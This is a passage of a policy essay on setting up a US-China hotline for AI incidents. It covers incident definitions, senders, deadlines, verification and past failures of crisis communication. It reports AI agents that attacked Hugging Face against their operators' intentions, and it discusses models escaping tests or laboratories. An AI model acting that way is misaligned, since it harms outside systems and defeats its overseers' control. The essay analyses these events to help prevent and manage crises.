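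The trade dispute makes delay more likely. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. The two countries' trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. The AI talks run through trade officials, who have access to both leaders, but this arrangement also makes it easier for either government to suspend the talks in a quarrel over tariffs.

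### What counts as an incident

Officials who must decide quickly whether to call a rival government need a fairly simple criterion, but the United States and China have no shared one. A model that escapes a test without hurting anyone may fall outside both countries' reporting rules. Before the summit, Bessent mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups as risks the channel might cover, according to Arab48. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September talks to find a way to define urgent safety concerns.

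The November outages in the United States show how hard it is to define an AI incident. They hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency's communications network. The Business Times' *Trump lands in China for historic three-way meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) connects the public alarm to newly identified software flaws and the constant updates needed to repair them. If AI finds a flaw and a rushed repair grounds aircraft, officials could reasonably disagree about whether that is an AI incident.

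The International Health Regulations are a possible model. They require a government to notify the WHO of an outbreak that meets at least two of four conditions: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread across borders, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The conditions for AI could be that a system acted against its operators' intentions, that they have failed to stop it, that it has reached computers outside their control, and that it could reach the other country. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have met at least two of these conditions, although nobody was hurt.

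Lee and Hedlin suggest a different starting point, a framework by the Chinese developer Z.ai and the research group Concordia AI. It puts models in a green zone if they are safe to release in full, a yellow zone if they need a staged release or restricted access, and a red zone if release must wait for a review. Shared categories would help officials describe how dangerous a model is, but officials would still need a separate test for what the model has done.

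### Who sends the warning, and what they know

Whoever sends a warning needs the authority to speak for the government and enough facts to make the warning useful. Neither country has publicly named a sender. In Washington, Bessent leads the talks, Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force coordinates with the companies, and the Commerce Department has the technical testers. In Beijing, the commerce ministry hosts the talks, while the CAC receives the incident reports. At Geneva in 2024, the foreign ministry led a delegation that included the CAC and the industry ministry, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The officials who would handle a crisis may therefore not be the ones who attended earlier talks.

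Asia Society points out that the Geneva channel, and the State Department post that helped to run it, did not survive the change of American president. A permanent duty office would be less vulnerable to turnover than an arrangement between two politicians.

Lee and Hedlin think the lack of information is a more urgent problem than who should send a warning, because the companies don't give either government the facts a warning would need to include. Technical staff are scarce too. The American testing centre has about $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart, and China has no single specialised body with a similar mandate.

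For the United States, Lee and Hedlin recommend compulsory testing of frontier models, with an industry body or government agency choosing and paying the auditors. For China, they want the CAC to set reporting rules and technical institutes to check the results. These reforms are sensible but would take years, whereas a basic channel needs only a phone number at each leading developer and someone in government who may call it at any hour.

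### How fast, and how to check

The September texts set no deadline for warnings. By contrast, the health regulations require governments to give notice within 24 hours of assessing an event, and the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents requires notice "forthwith". The closest Chinese-American precedent is weaker. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that each country should give timely answers to the other's requests about malicious cyber activity, with a hotline for difficult cases, but they did not define "timely".

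A deadline can start only when the government knows something. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a 24-hour rule would have been useless if the first message had to name the model. A better rule would require a short notice within a day, listing the symptoms and any suspicious network addresses, and an explanation later.

The government that receives a warning has to decide whether to believe it. To check it, the two governments could compare the traces an attack had left on each side, as OpenAI and Hugging Face could in July, without either having to open its laboratories.

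Washington could check a reported fault more easily than Beijing could. American testers can download an open-weight Chinese model and try to reproduce the fault, but Chinese testers can't do that with a closed American model. Trump's refusal to open American AI to China makes that unlikely to change soon. In *AI Dialogue with China*, R Street, an American think tank that favours light regulation, accepts crisis channels because they would not constrain American developers, but warns against letting the talks drift towards enforceable limits. A channel used only to exchange evidence about accidents should satisfy that condition.

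### Whether anyone answers

American officials doubt, with reason, that Beijing would answer the phone in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 a US Navy reconnaissance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter about 110 km from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island. Chinese officials did not return the American embassy's calls for roughly twelve hours, although the two presidents had had a direct telephone line since 1998. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, complained that it was sometimes hard to get the Chinese to answer the phone when very difficult issues arose.

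On 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined.

China saw both requests differently. In 2001 it blamed the American crew for the collision and for landing without permission, and it wanted an apology first. In 2023 it maintained the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course. Its defence ministry said the United States had used force irresponsibly and had not created a proper atmosphere for a call. Chinese officials have reportedly compared crisis hotlines to seat belts for a speeding driver, arguing that hotlines make it safer for American forces to operate close to China's coast.

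Slow decisions probably contributed as well. In 2001 no Chinese diplomat could safely say much until the leadership had settled its position, and the leadership depended on the navy's version of events. This would be a serious problem in an AI accident, when the first report the leadership receives might also be wrong.

Beijing has sometimes taken American calls. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the top American officer, phoned General Li Zuocheng to assure him that the United States was not about to attack, and Li answered both times. Washington has cut contacts too, restricting military exchanges after the 2001 collision. These few cases suggest that Beijing answers when a call offers reassurance and refuses when answering might look like accepting blame. If so, China would probably answer an American call warning it about an American model, but would be more likely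 to ignore a demand to explain what a Chinese model was doing.

Supporters of hotlines usually cite the one between Washington and Moscow. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, published in Lawfare, Ruhl (2024) proposed a similar arrangement for AI. He notes that the Soviet ambassador relied on a telegraph messenger during the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders later used the 1963 hotline during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Its operators exchange test messages every hour, so each side knows that somebody is there. The 2001 collision between a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter is a reminder that setting up a line doesn't by itself create a habit of regular contact.

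Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, therefore prefer to copy the two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea. They argue that such talks last if they are frequent, narrow and useful in practice to both sides. The naval talks met in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026, while Trump was in Shenzhen, and the officers agreed an agenda for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). But Beijing suspended these talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. Regular meetings seem to continue through ordinary friction, but not always through the periods when a warning would matter most.

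### What consolidation would change

A government with firm control of its laboratories could make the channel much more useful. It could demand the facts from a developer, assure the other government that the developer had stopped a training run, and ensure that the run stayed stopped.

The same control would let a government keep quiet about an incident. Intelligence officials in either country might see a warning as helping an enemy. Military control would make silence even more tempting, because admitting a failure would reveal that the project existed and roughly how capable it was.

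American companies can publish a warning without asking permission. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, so Chinese security teams could read about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. An official call to Beijing at that point would have added little. Chinese companies have less freedom to publish such warnings, so a warning from China would depend more on the official channel.

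The channel would be most useful while an accident is still secret, but that is when governments would have the least reason to use it. If a Chinese AI agent were already attacking American hospitals, Washington would find out anyway, and Beijing would gain from explaining that it had not ordered the attack. If a model nearly escaped from a laboratory, the rival government would have no way to tell. In an interview for Brookings (2026), Edelman discussed the institution's long-running unofficial talks with Tsinghua University and described the relationship as one of mutual interest without mutual trust. Mutual interest gives governments much less reason to disclose a near miss than to report an attack in progress.

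If an American AI system were accidentally attacking Chinese infrastructure, there is perhaps a 55% chance that Washington would warn Beijing within a day of realising it. The chance of a Chinese warning if the roles were reversed is nearer 35%, mainly because more officials would have to approve the message. The chance that either government would warn the other about a near miss that had stayed inside a laboratory is below 10%. These estimates would rise if the two governments named their duty offices and exchanged regular test messages, neither of which requires sharing technology.
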